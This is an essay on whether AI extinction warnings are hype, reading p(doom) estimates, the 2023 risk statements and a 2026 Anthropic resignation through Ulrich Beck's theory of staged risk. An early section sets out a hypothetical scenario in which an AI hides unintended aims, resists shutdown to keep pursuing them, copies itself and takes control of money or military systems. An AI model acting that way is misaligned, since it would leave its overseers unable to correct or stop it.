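# Are AI Extinction Warnings Hype? Ulrich Beck on the Staging of Risk

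## What is the dispute about AI extinction warnings?

An AI extinction warning is a public statement that advanced artificial intelligence could kill all or nearly all humans. Many of the best-known warnings come from people who build AI and have continued to build it. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that places the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. The signatories included chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic (which makes Claude).

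The debate over AI extinction revived and intensified in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), backed him but stayed at Anthropic. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger wrote in a post quoted in Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a figure of at least 10% and called it "ridiculously high". Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it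 without more robust alignment. He had just joined OpenAI's board, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

To an outsider this is very odd behaviour. Axios compares it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who thinks the fear of extinction is widely exaggerated, calls it a paradox that some of the technology's most aggressive developers signed the 2023 statement (Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). Richard Seymour, a critic of the builders, summarises their answer in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). They argue that if conscientious people hold back, less scrupulous ones will build the same thing without the safeguards. That answer is coherent,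 but it also gives each company a justification for carrying on, so it has done little to calm suspicion.

### The feared outcome

Suppose that companies build AI systems more capable than people at planning, programming, persuasion and science. Such a system would get its aims from training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the system until its output scores well, rather than from engineers writing them by hand. Those aims may differ from what its makers intended. A capable system with an unintended aim would have reason to conceal it and to resist shutdown, since it could achieve nothing once switched off. If it could also copy itself onto other computers and gain control of money, laboratories or military systems, people might become unable to correct or stop it. Their survival would then depend on whether its aim happened to allow it.

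Seymour traces the basic idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that a machine can gain capabilities without gaining ethical goals or goals that match its designers'. In many versions, AI systems also design better AI systems, faster than people can follow. Another route to disaster is that people stay in charge of the AI and use it to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) treats both as paths to catastrophe, and people who quote a single number for the danger often have both in mind.

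Critics reject different steps in the argument that AI could cause extinction. Seymour denies that a language model has goals in the sense the argument requires. He says researchers observe a regularity in the model's output, call it a goal, and then treat it as a cause. Klainerman grants that AI will beat people at more and more tasks, but sees no evidence that it can keep improving itself without people supplying the new ideas.

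### What a p(doom) figure is

People who work on AI often express their worry as a percentage called p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI will lead to extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a scholarly overview, notes that there is no standard method for estimating it. AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no past rate to use. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in developing AI, puts his own figure at 10% to 20%. According to Axios, he told CNN that people who give such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling".

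A gut feeling can still be useful when it comes from someone who knows the systems. The bigger problem is that two p(doom) figures may not refer to the same event. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a web page that collects these estimates, finds at least four different questions behind them: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will just go very badly. The time periods and conditions also vary.

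| Who | Figure | Event | Period and conditions | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | Shendruk |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | extinction | three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Klainerman |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | extinction | no period given | Klainerman |
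| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no period given | Axios |
| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 2022 | 0.38% | extinction | by 2100 | Globaia |

A person could hold both Amodei's 25% and his colleague Hubinger's 10%, because the first is the chance that things go really badly and the second is the chance that everyone is killed. Writers fairly often move from one outcome to the other without noting the difference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, cites Amodei's earlier estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" in a passage that leads up to what "avoiding extinction" would require.

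The time frame can also change when a forecast is repeated. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which from September 2026 means by 2036. Coxon had spoken of the end of the decade, and Shendruk, in a sharp critique of Hubinger's 10% figure, restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030, about six years earlier than Hubinger's wording implies.

Some arithmetic shows how much the period matters. Globaia converts dated forecasts into yearly ones by supposing that people face the same yearly chance p in each of n years, so that the total chance P satisfies 1 − P = (1 − p)^n. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 then comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year. Hubinger's 10% over ten years, put through the same formula, comes to slightly more than 1 in 100 a year. The raw percentages differ by a factor of about 26, and the yearly ones by a factor of about 200. (The formula assumes a constant danger,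 which probably nobody in this debate believes, and the superforecasters answered four years earlier, so this is only a rough guide.)

Surveys have the same problem. In 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, with several co-authors, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. One version asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026); a minority with very high answers pulled the mean up. That wording combines two outcomes that other people distinguish. In an internet forum poll, *quick polls on agi doom*, about 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment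 as doom. The sample is too small to prove much, but the split is plausible. A post on the same forum, *stop talking about p doom*, urges people who want to reduce the danger to drop the term "p doom", because those who use it talk past each other.

### Three readings of the warnings

One reading is that extinction warnings advertise AI and its makers, whether or not the speaker intends it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies with enormous valuations need to sell enormous power, and that no technology sounds more powerful than one that could end the species. Seymour uses Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype", which means criticism that both feeds on hype and adds to it. Some critics also suspect that the people issuing the warnings want to shape regulation.

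According to the distraction reading, the warnings draw attention, money or regulation away from harms AI does now. The AI critic Gary Marcus complains that AI is already causing harm and that a constant focus on end-of-the-world fantasies has made matters worse (Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). Klainerman wants people to focus first on those who use AI to concentrate power, manipulate others or evade responsibility.

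On the anticipation reading, the warnings are a reasonable response to evidence of a danger that people must address before it arrives. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Engineers made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes, but an irreversible loss of control over AI might leave nobody to study what went wrong.

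A warning can be sincere, profitable and true all at once, though people tend to argue as if only one of these readings could be right. A company that makes smoke alarms profits because houses burn down, and its staff may also sincerely worry about fires. The comparison is generous to AI companies, which also sell the product they are warning about. The better critics accept that these readings overlap. Serazio says that real risks and the rewards of a stock-market flotation are "not mutually exclusive". Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say.

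The readings are not quite independent, though. Someone can hold the marketing reading without any opinion on whether AI is dangerous, because an advertisement may be accurate. The distraction reading is harder to separate from that question. If the chance of extinction is negligible, time spent on it is wasted. But if the chance is one in ten within a decade, it is hard to call the attention misplaced, and critics can only object to how much of it there is. So anyone who presses the distraction reading needs to give at least a rough estimate of the danger.

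### Four questions inside the word "hype"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "hype", which people use to answer several questions in one breath. There are at least four:

1. Is the warning true, or at least well supported?
2. Does the speaker believe it?
3. Does the speaker, or the speaker's employer, gain from it?
4. What does it do to public attention?

Each question calls for different evidence. For the first, the relevant evidence is what AI systems can do, how they behave in tests and whether the steps of the scenario hold up. For the second, it helps to know what speakers have said over the years and what they have given up to say it. Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk more freely about the dangers, as Ball recounts in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Share prices, investment and contracts are relevant to the third question. News coverage,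 research budgets and what legislatures work on are relevant to the fourth, and the speaker's motives hardly matter to that question.

Arguments go wrong when people treat an answer to one question as an answer to another, as in the reaction to Hubinger's post. According to Axios, people widely took it for either a disastrous slip or calculated fear marketing, since it came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. The timing is a reason to examine closely what Anthropic stood to gain, but it is much weaker evidence about Hubinger's beliefs and has almost no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone.

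The opposite mistake, which is just as common, is to trust a forecast because the people making it are sincere or build the technology. Ball objects to the assumption that the people making the technology surely know best. Skill at building AI systems is not obviously skill at predicting what those systems will do to civilisation. Marcus separates the question of sincerity from the question of accuracy. He rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030, yet he defends Coxon against attacks on his character and values his testimony about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think (Marcus).

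### Why Ulrich Beck

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) spent much of his career studying dangers that people argue about before they happen. He made his name with *Risk Society*, published in German in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. Earlier societies had mostly feared things they attributed to nature or God, such as floods, plagues and bad harvests. Beck argued that advanced industrial societies are increasingly occupied with dangers they produce themselves through science, industry and political decisions, and his central cases were pollution and radioactivity. Because these dangers follow from human decisions, people can always ask who is responsible, and they come to suspect that the institutions they trusted to keep them safe are a source of the danger. AI companies fit this description closely, because they make the hazard and also offer to protect people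 from it.

Beck also objected to reducing a danger to a number. Looking back on his 1986 book in a lecture at the London School of Economics (Beck (2006), in *Living in the world risk society*), he recalled criticising the "mathematicized morality" of expert talk about risk. He had insisted that a risk is more than the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, because some people have far more power than others to define what counts as a risk. The objection applies fairly easily to the p(doom) estimates that chief executives are now asked to give.

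In the same lecture, he addressed the charge that all this is hysteria, a politics of fear stirred up by the mass media. That is close to what people now mean when they call the AI warnings hype. He began his reply by distinguishing a catastrophe from the anticipation of one, and he used the word "risk" only for the anticipation. An anticipated catastrophe can influence governments, markets and voters whether or not it happens.

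Beck's theory bears on the AI dispute because nobody has seen an AI system wipe out a species, and the public learns of the danger through researchers' posts, probability estimates, television interviews and films. His later work deals with that process, which he called staging, and with the rules and institutions that settle whose account of a danger counts, which he called relations of definition. His ideas are most useful for examining who gains from the warnings and how they attract public attention. They do not settle whether AI could cause extinction. Beck died on 1 January 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, and saw none of the warnings discussed here, so other people have applied his theory to them.

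## What did Ulrich Beck mean by the staging of risk?

In the summer of 2006, British police arrested a group of men suspected of planning to blow up several airliners between Heathrow and the United States with liquid explosives. No attack took place. Less than three months later, on 6 November, a European Union regulation began severely restricting the liquids passengers could carry into the cabin. Beck used the episode in the introduction to his book *World at Risk* (published in German in 2007 and in English in 2009). He noted that the rules limited the freedom of millions of people for the foreseeable future, and that passengers accepted them without protest.

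Hardly anyone in those security queues had ever seen a liquid bomb. They knew about the danger from police statements and news reports, and after November from the queue itself, where they had to give up their water because a bottle could contain explosives. Beck called this staging. People use images, numbers, stories, experts and media to bring a catastrophe that has not happened into public view, and other people then act on it.

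Beck used "staging", a word that suggests fakery in ordinary English, to mean representing a future catastrophe to people in the present. *Revisiting Risk Society* (Culver, Egner and colleagues, 2011) recounts a conversation that a group of scholars had with Beck in Munich in July 2010. One of them, the geographer Heike Egner, explains that staging, as Beck used the term in his book, does not mean deliberate fraud. A future catastrophe, whether real or invented, can affect what people do now only if someone represents it to them. Beck believed the airliner plot was real, and the public still needed police and journalists to tell them about it.

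### How an anticipated catastrophe forces action

Beck gave the most compact version of the argument in his London lecture of 2006. It builds on his distinction between a catastrophe and the anticipation of one. A catastrophe happens at a particular place and time, to particular people, while an anticipated one is not yet tied to any of these. People can disagree about it in a way they cannot disagree about a flood that is already in their homes. In *World Risk Society and Ecoglobalism*, Mayer quotes a phrase from Beck's book that describes risk as "the controversial reality of the possible".

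Beck borrowed from the sociologist Joost van Loon the idea that risks in this sense are always "becoming real" but never fully real. If the bombs had exploded over the Atlantic, that would have been a catastrophe, and the risk would then have been another attack, a war, or new limits on civil liberties.

The next step sounds extreme. Without techniques of visualisation, symbols and mass media, Beck told his audience, risks "are nothing at all". Taken literally, that would make a leaking reactor harmless until a camera crew turned up. A more defensible reading is that an unnoticed hazard can make people ill but cannot yet frighten voters, move share prices or lead to a law. Many of the hazards he cared about are also ones that nobody can notice unaided. People cannot see or taste radiation, so they depend on someone with an instrument, and then on someone who turns the reading into a map or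 a headline. According to Mayer, Beck counted even probability calculations among the imaginative means by which people fill in an unknown future, alongside religion and literature. (A p(doom) figure would be one of these.)

Once people anticipate destruction, Beck argued, they come under pressure to act, and it is "irrelevant" whether their world is objectively safer than all others. In another case from the introduction to his book, a small German environmental group and its European partners protested against a planned nuclear power station at Belene in Bulgaria, and two large banks withdrew their financing. The banks cited the risk to their reputation and did not claim to have found anything wrong with the project, even on environmental grounds. The project lost this financing because people anticipated an accident, though nobody had changed their estimate of how likely one was.

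People can also stage safety. In the lecture, Beck mocked ministers who jump into rivers or get their children to eat hamburgers to prove that everything is under control. He thought such displays backfire because they promise complete security, so every later accident or doubt looks like a broken promise. He also told of a conference in Britain where a distinguished colleague suggested that the risk society was a German idea with a taste of wealth and security, which Britain could not afford. The crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease, followed a couple of months later.

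Beck presented the staging of risk as characteristic of recent decades. The historian Lawrence Culver, who took part in the Munich conversation, doubts this. During the Cold War, American schoolchildren practised hiding under their desks, cities drew up evacuation plans, and governments displayed their nuclear weapons through repeated tests. Culver sees this as the staging of a far more urgent risk than the one behind "the relative tedium of an airport security line". He seems right about the history, but his objection changes only when the staging began. The nuclear drills are a good example of the mechanism Beck described.

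### Why a probability was not enough

In *World at Risk*, a 2008 lecture in Seoul that shares its title with his book, Beck distinguished danger, which nature causes, from risk, which presupposes a human decision. He called the hazards that modern societies produce themselves "manufactured uncertainties". Every risk therefore has a decision-maker, and the people who take the risk and profit from it are usually not the people who suffer if it goes wrong.

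Because of that gap, he refused to define risk as probability multiplied by harm. Suppose one chemical plant has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an explosion that would kill 1,000 people, and another reliably kills one worker a year. Each has an expected toll of one death a year. But the explosion might wipe out a town whose residents never agreed to the plant and earn nothing from it, while the other plant kills only the company's own workers. A regulator who treats the two as equal has made a moral choice, and the arithmetic makes that choice hard to see. This is a good argument that expected harm leaves something out, but a town deciding which plant to allow would still want to know the expected harm from each.

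Beck's deeper objection was that global risks may have no trustworthy figure to multiply. In both lectures he gave these risks three features. First, they are delocalised. Climate change crosses borders, nuclear waste outlasts the generation that made it, and the causes of a financial crisis are too tangled for anyone to assign blame reliably. Second, their consequences are incalculable. Beck relied on the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, who had distinguished calculable from incalculable uncertainty. Keynes's example was the price of copper in twenty years' time, for which he saw no scientific basis for any probability.

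The remaining feature is that nobody can compensate for the loss. Industrial societies learned to live with accidents partly because someone could pay for the damage, and insurance spread the cost. If the climate has changed irreversibly, payment comes too late. Beck adopted the French scholar François Ewald's idea that precaution then replaces the logic of compensation. Precaution means acting to prevent harms whose existence nobody has yet proved. Trial and error also stops working, since there may be no chance to try again.

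Beck concluded that if a catastrophe could threaten everyone, people can no longer calculate the risk from past experience and must take even improbable scenarios into account. They must add "imagination, suspicion, fiction, fear" to their knowledge. Ewald compared the proper attitude to that of Descartes, who imagined a deceiving demon to find out what he could still be certain of.

This is too hasty, because Keynes's ignorance about the future price of copper did not make every price equally believable. People can often say that one scenario is better supported than another without having a precise probability for either. Beck granted in Seoul that the new risks are "to a degree knowable through science". Without such a ranking, Ewald's method has no stopping point, since a person can imagine a demon behind any undertaking, including the precaution. For example, a government that shut its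 nuclear plants for fear of an accident would also have to imagine the worst about whatever replaced them.

Beck pointed out that people who assume there is no danger are also acting without knowing, and that this can be just as hazardous. Sceptics therefore can't treat that assumption as a safe default, but his point doesn't settle how much anyone should spend on a danger that might not exist.

### Staged terrorism and staged climate change

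Terrorists stage a risk on purpose. In the Seoul lecture, Beck described the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an explosion in New York and in every living room with a television. The attacks left a lasting expectation that such a thing, however improbable it seemed, was possible and could happen again anywhere. Beck wrote that expectation is both the medium and the goal of this kind of staging. Attackers with modest means can therefore achieve enormous effects, provided that other people spread the expectation. Beck thought that Western media, politicians and armed forces had unintentionally helped to create the global anticipation of terrorism, and he urged his audience to stop looking at the world through Al Qaida's glasses.

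Climate catastrophe is an unintended side effect of activities such as burning coal. Scientists, campaigners and politicians stage the risk, mostly in the hope of preventing what they depict. Beck cited Al Gore, who won a Nobel prize for what Beck called his slide show, and the Australian election of late 2007, in which few voters could have had direct experience of a changing climate. He offered the election as proof that a hypothetical future can mobilise people. That is plausible, but he gave no evidence about how Australians decided their vote, and many things affect elections.

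Beck wanted the public to resist the staging of terrorism but respond to the staging of climate change. Since both are staged, staging cannot explain the difference. He treated them differently partly because terrorists gain from fear, so people who spread it serve the attackers' purpose, and partly because he believed the climate scientists. He said climate change is "virtual" in the sense that people know of it through models and media, but that this "does not mean it is untrue".

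Beck mentions artificial intelligence once in the London lecture, as a means of deliberate attack. After saying that genetic technology, nanotechnology and robotics were opening a Pandora's box, he warned that genetic modification, communications technology and artificial intelligence, which people were starting to combine, undermine the state's monopoly on the use of force. Unless governments acted soon at a global level, he said, they would leave the door open to an "individualization of war". Beck was worried here about small groups or individuals acquiring the destructive power of armies, and did not consider an AI system that pursues its own aim.

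### Who gets to define a risk

Karl Marx held that the power structure of a capitalist society rests on its relations of production, roughly who owns the factories and who has to work in them. Beck proposed that "relations of definition", the rules, institutions and capacities by which people identify risks, play the same part in a risk society. Someone who controls the laboratories, the safety standards and the data has power over what everyone else can establish. He suggested studying that power through four groups of questions:

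1. Who determines how hazardous a product or technology is, and who bears responsibility: the people who produce the risk, those who benefit from it or those it may harm?
2. What do people know, and not know, about the causes and scale of the danger? Who sets the standard for accepting that one thing caused another, and who has a right to demand information from whom?
3. What counts as proof when everyone's knowledge is contested and merely probable?
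4. Who decides on compensation, how do authorities put precaution into practice, and how far do the people most affected help to write the rules?

Beck's account of SARS, the respiratory disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003, shows what we can learn from these questions. The Chinese government at first played down the outbreak and concealed its extent, which it could do because it held the information and nobody in China could force it to disclose it. But the virus crossed borders, and the secrecy itself caused alarm abroad. Hospitals in Hong Kong and other Asian cities began working with the World Health Organization and with American disease specialists in Atlanta. Officials divided territory into infected and SARS-free zones with different rules of conduct. Beck says the Chinese authorities eventually gave in to the demands of international risk management. A network of doctors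 and health agencies, which had better information and could affect trade and travel, had taken over much of the government's power to define the risk.

The question about proof probably matters most in a dispute about a new technology. In London, Beck contrasted two philosophies: on one, a thing is safe until someone proves it dangerous, and on the other, nothing is safe until someone proves it harmless. When the evidence is thin, neither side can prove much, so whoever has to supply the proof tends to lose. Two countries could then read the same studies of a genetically modified crop, agree about the biology, and still reach opposite decisions.

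Responsibility can disappear under such rules. Beck complained that institutions that could not settle the long-term effects of genetically modified food left the decision to the "responsible consumer", who knew even less. In *Emancipatory catastrophism*, Beck (2015) called the same problem on a world scale "organized irresponsibility". The people who make the decisions behind climate change do not have to answer to those it harms, who have no real part in those decisions.

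Those with the power to define a risk can overstate or understate it. A manufacturer usually wants the public to think a danger is small, while a security agency may want it to look large. Culver reports that Beck, in the Munich conversation, spoke of a self-interested security state amplifying risk. In the London lecture, Beck had said more generally that powerful actors can maximise risks for others and minimise them for themselves. When a powerful organisation defines a risk, one therefore has to ask whether it would benefit from making the risk look larger or smaller, and some organisations would benefit from both.

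### Denial, apathy and transformation

Beck told his London audience that people who experience risk as omnipresent have only three possible reactions: denial, apathy or transformation. He thought denial was largely built into modern culture and likened apathy to postmodern nihilism, but he was mainly interested in transformation.

Gijs Mom, a historian of technology who studies cars and contributed to the volume by Culver and colleagues, doubts that fear and seriousness are the only possible responses to a constant threat. Motorists know that driving can kill them, and they harden themselves to the thought so that traffic can keep moving. Some even enjoy the danger, as hot rod builders did in interwar America. Mom admits he cannot picture a daredevil flying over a smouldering Chernobyl for fun, so thrill-seeking may have little to do with global risks. But hardening is not one of Beck's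 three reactions. A person can fully accept that a danger exists, stay cheerful and go to work. This is not quite denial or apathy, and it is perhaps how most people live with most dangers.

Beck took his hope for transformation from the philosopher Hannah Arendt. The shock of danger stops people from taking the existing order for granted, and so makes a new beginning possible. A shared danger also forces people to talk to others they would rather avoid. Beck pointed out that residents now protest before a company builds a power plant, international campaign groups scrutinise an oil field before anyone drills, and people who never had a say in such decisions gain one. In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* (2009) he wrote of "risk communities" that are not held together by common descent or location.

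By 2015 Beck had developed this hope into a theory he called emancipatory catastrophism. It dealt with the good side effects of bad things, whereas much of his earlier work had been about the harmful side effects of good things, such as the pollution that comes with prosperity. Beck argued that when people anticipate a global catastrophe, they feel that it violates something sacred about human existence. This produces an "anthropological shock", an experience that marks a population's memory and changes how it sees the future. The shock can lead to a "social catharsis", in which people connect issues they had always treated as separate and arrive at new ideas of what justice requires.

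Beck's main case was Hurricane Katrina, which struck Louisiana in August 2005. Researchers had already shown that some groups are far more vulnerable to floods than others, but Beck says that activists and academics did not treat flooding as an issue of environmental justice until Katrina. They then linked the flood to the history of American racism, and scholars in other countries began to study their own floods in similar terms. Beck stressed that particular groups have to explain what the threat is, who its victims are, who is responsible and what everyone else should do, because a disaster does not make these things clear by itself.

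Katrina is an awkward case for a theory about anticipation, because people were shocked by the bodies and flooded streets they saw. It shows that an actual catastrophe can change how people think, but it is much weaker evidence that the prospect of one can. Much of the change Beck documented was also in academic writing, in what he called "a small but growing body of literature".

Anticipation also does not reliably push politics in the direction Beck wanted. Egner notes that after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Germany took a strict line against nuclear power, while Sweden, France, the United States and even Japan were more moderate. She finds Beck's slogan "cooperate or fail" optimistic, if not naive, and asks who gets to decide what counts as failing. Beck himself supplied some of the counter-evidence, noting that fear during the SARS epidemic gave new legitimacy to authoritarian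 measures in parts of Asia. He conceded in London that the vast majority of people seem to choose security over freedom when faced with a choice between them.

A different worry comes from the 2015 article, where Beck suggested that it might be reasonable to shut down all nuclear plants, whether or not they are safer than the Japanese ones, because this would deal with the problem of spent fuel and a turn to wind and solar power is worthwhile anyway. He may be right, but then the case for closure rests on those two reasons, and the fear of a meltdown only helps win political support for it. Someone who reasons like this has little cause to ask whether the fear was accurate, and people with much worse aims can reason in the same way.

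### Can Beck call an alarm false?

If objective safety is irrelevant, it is hard to see how Beck could ever say that the public is frightened of the wrong thing. The best defence is that he was only asking how people respond to perceived risks. Depositors who believe a bank is about to fail will queue to withdraw their money whether or not the bank is sound. Beck's claim holds for a sociologist explaining the queue, who can ignore the bank's accounts, but not for a depositor deciding whether to join the queue or a regulator deciding whether to rescue the bank.

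This also explains how Beck could be both a realist and a constructivist without contradicting himself. A realist about something holds that it exists whatever anyone thinks of it, while a constructivist holds that people bring it about through their practices and descriptions. Beck took these positions about different things. In his Seoul lecture he insisted that "relations of definition" be understood "in a constructivist sense", and Mayer quotes his claim that staging sets going a "social production and construction of reality". But in the same lecture he treated the greenhouse effect as a physical fact for which the industrial West was mainly responsible. Greenhouse gases warm the planet whatever anyone believes, but societies construct that warming as a political problem, with victims, culprits and a place on the agenda.

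The two halves fit together, but Beck's vocabulary makes them hard to distinguish. He used "risk" for the anticipation and "catastrophe" for the event, and in Seoul he reserved "danger" for what nature causes. That leaves no settled word for a man-made hazard that nobody has yet noticed. He believed in such hazards, since he opened the London lecture with coolants that threatened the ozone layer for decades before anyone suspected it. A theory in which risks are nothing without media needs another term for what was happening in those decades. Without one, it is hard to say that the public has missed a real danger or is alarmed about one that doesn't exist. In *The Metamorphosis of the World*, a review of Beck's last book, Mythen offers a "critical but sympathetic" assessment of his late theory that global risks are transforming the social and political order, and argues that this theory breaks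 new ground "despite elisions".

Scientists who study risk produce much of what the public fears, and they have reason to stress the importance of their subject, not least to win research funding. In Munich, Egner asked Beck whether people live in a risky world mainly because he had staged it by inventing the risk society. She writes that after a long pause he agreed, at least in part. More talk about risk need not mean that the real risks have grown.

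The answer was honest, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to measure danger by the amount of public concern. Burgess, Wardman and Mythen quote Mike Power, who explains that Beck's ideas appeal where people are increasingly conscious of risks they have produced themselves and doubt that regulators can cope. If he is right, the success of *Risk Society* is evidence of that mood but doesn't show whether it was justified. A scientist's interest in funding also doesn't show that a warning is false, since climatologists need grants whether or not the planet is warming.

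In practice Beck did criticise alarms. He thought fear of terrorism had gone too far, and he cited the invasion of Iraq as a war fought partly to prevent something nobody could know. His complaints were usually about who gained from the fear and which freedoms people lost to it. These are strong reasons to distrust the people raising an alarm or to reject their policy, but they don't show that the feared event is unlikely. In Seoul he also warned that societies may anticipate "the wrong kind of risk", concentrating on threats that seem calculable and overlooking the loss of civil liberty. But calling a risk the wrong one requires some standard for comparing how likely or how bad different risks are, and he never supplied one.

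Beck's theory can explain how a distant danger becomes a public fact, and why one group's fears lead to laws while another's do not. Establishing whether the danger exists requires evidence about the hazard itself, such as tests on the explosive, measurements of the atmosphere, or the record of similar reactors. His four groups of questions can help to locate that evidence and show who is keeping it from whom, but they cannot replace it.

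In his London lecture, Beck said that the boundary between rationality and hysteria blurs when people have to imagine the worst. Politicians have an incentive to overreact, because ignoring a disaster harms them more than taking a precaution nobody needed, and he foresaw a "diabolical power game with the hysteria of not-knowing". At the end of the lecture, he asked where prudent concern becomes crippling fear, and who decides. He observed that scientists contradict one another and change their minds, while politicians deny risks and the media dramatise them to keep their audience. He admitted that he did not know the answer either, and recommended treating the omnipresence of risk with a little irony.

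## How did human extinction by AI become a publicly anticipated catastrophe?

For about half a century, the people who worried that a machine might wipe out humanity were mostly mathematicians, philosophers, programmers and science fiction readers. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the central idea in the mid-1960s. A machine more intelligent than any person could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces the idea from Good to Bostrom's 2014 work, by way of the writers Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who popularised it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded an institute in 2000 to build such a machine quickly. He later concluded that the machine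 would probably kill everyone, and the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began working to prevent that outcome.

These writers made the danger vivid through thought experiments. In Bostrom's best-known one, a machine told to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people. The story shows how a machine could do great harm without hating anyone. But it had a weakness as a way to alarm the public. No company was making the machine, so nobody could name a culprit, protest outside a building or ask a minister what the government was doing about it.

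### Two public appeals in 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people making the argument had a product to point to. The following March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale dangers from technology, published an open letter calling on AI companies to pause work on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. More than a hundred prominent AI professionals and business leaders signed it, according to *Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024). The letter's technique was to put well-known names behind a public demand. It identified who was making the decision and what they should do instead, so anyone could check whether the companies had complied, which they had not.

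The *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison made the risk easier to imagine. Few readers could picture a misaligned superintelligence, but all of them had just lived through a pandemic and most had seen photographs of Hiroshima. The statement also left out nearly everything the signatories might have disagreed about, including the cause, date, probability and remedy. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed the call for a pause, but they signed this statement, which committed them to nothing in particular.

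Governments took up the language within months. Westerstrand and her co-authors recount that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, began to speak of existential threats after meeting the heads of companies including OpenAI and DeepMind, and that his deputy, Oliver Dowden, took the message to the United Nations in September. Britain held an international AI summit on 1 and 2 November. By then there was already a dispute over who gets to define the danger. Two days before the summit opened, 122 non-governmental organisations protested in a letter to Sunak that industry voices dominated the discussion and that it left out the problems of the people they represented.

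### What Anthropic wrote and what the headlines reported

Most people learn of a warning through a headline, which can be much stronger than the text. In June 2026 Anthropic published a blog post about AI systems that build other AI systems, and many news outlets reported that the company had called for a pause in AI development. The technology critic Karl Bode objected in *Selling You The End Of The World* that it had not. He quotes Anthropic's statement that if it were possible to slow development effectively, "we think that would likely be a good thing". The company immediately added that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up.

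That is a conditional opinion about a coordinated slowdown, and Anthropic did not promise to stop anything. Bode is right that the journalists who turned it into a call for a pause dropped the condition, which was most of the content. He goes too far when he dismisses the passage as "zero calorie fantasy fluff", because critics can now hold Anthropic to its written statement that slower progress would probably be good. He also treats the coverage as free marketing that Anthropic wanted. Anthropic may have welcomed it, but headline writers produced the exaggeration he documents, and his evidence doesn't show that the company asked for it.

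### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years, almost all of them at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. He added that executives and senior researchers choose more sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. He insisted that this was not a marketing stunt.

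Coxon's argument was narrower than the summaries of it. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure of the race but did not call it fake. In his view, researchers see the hazards and carry on because they fear their competitors, and private companies should not be making that decision alone. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its rivals, but he feared that it would have to.

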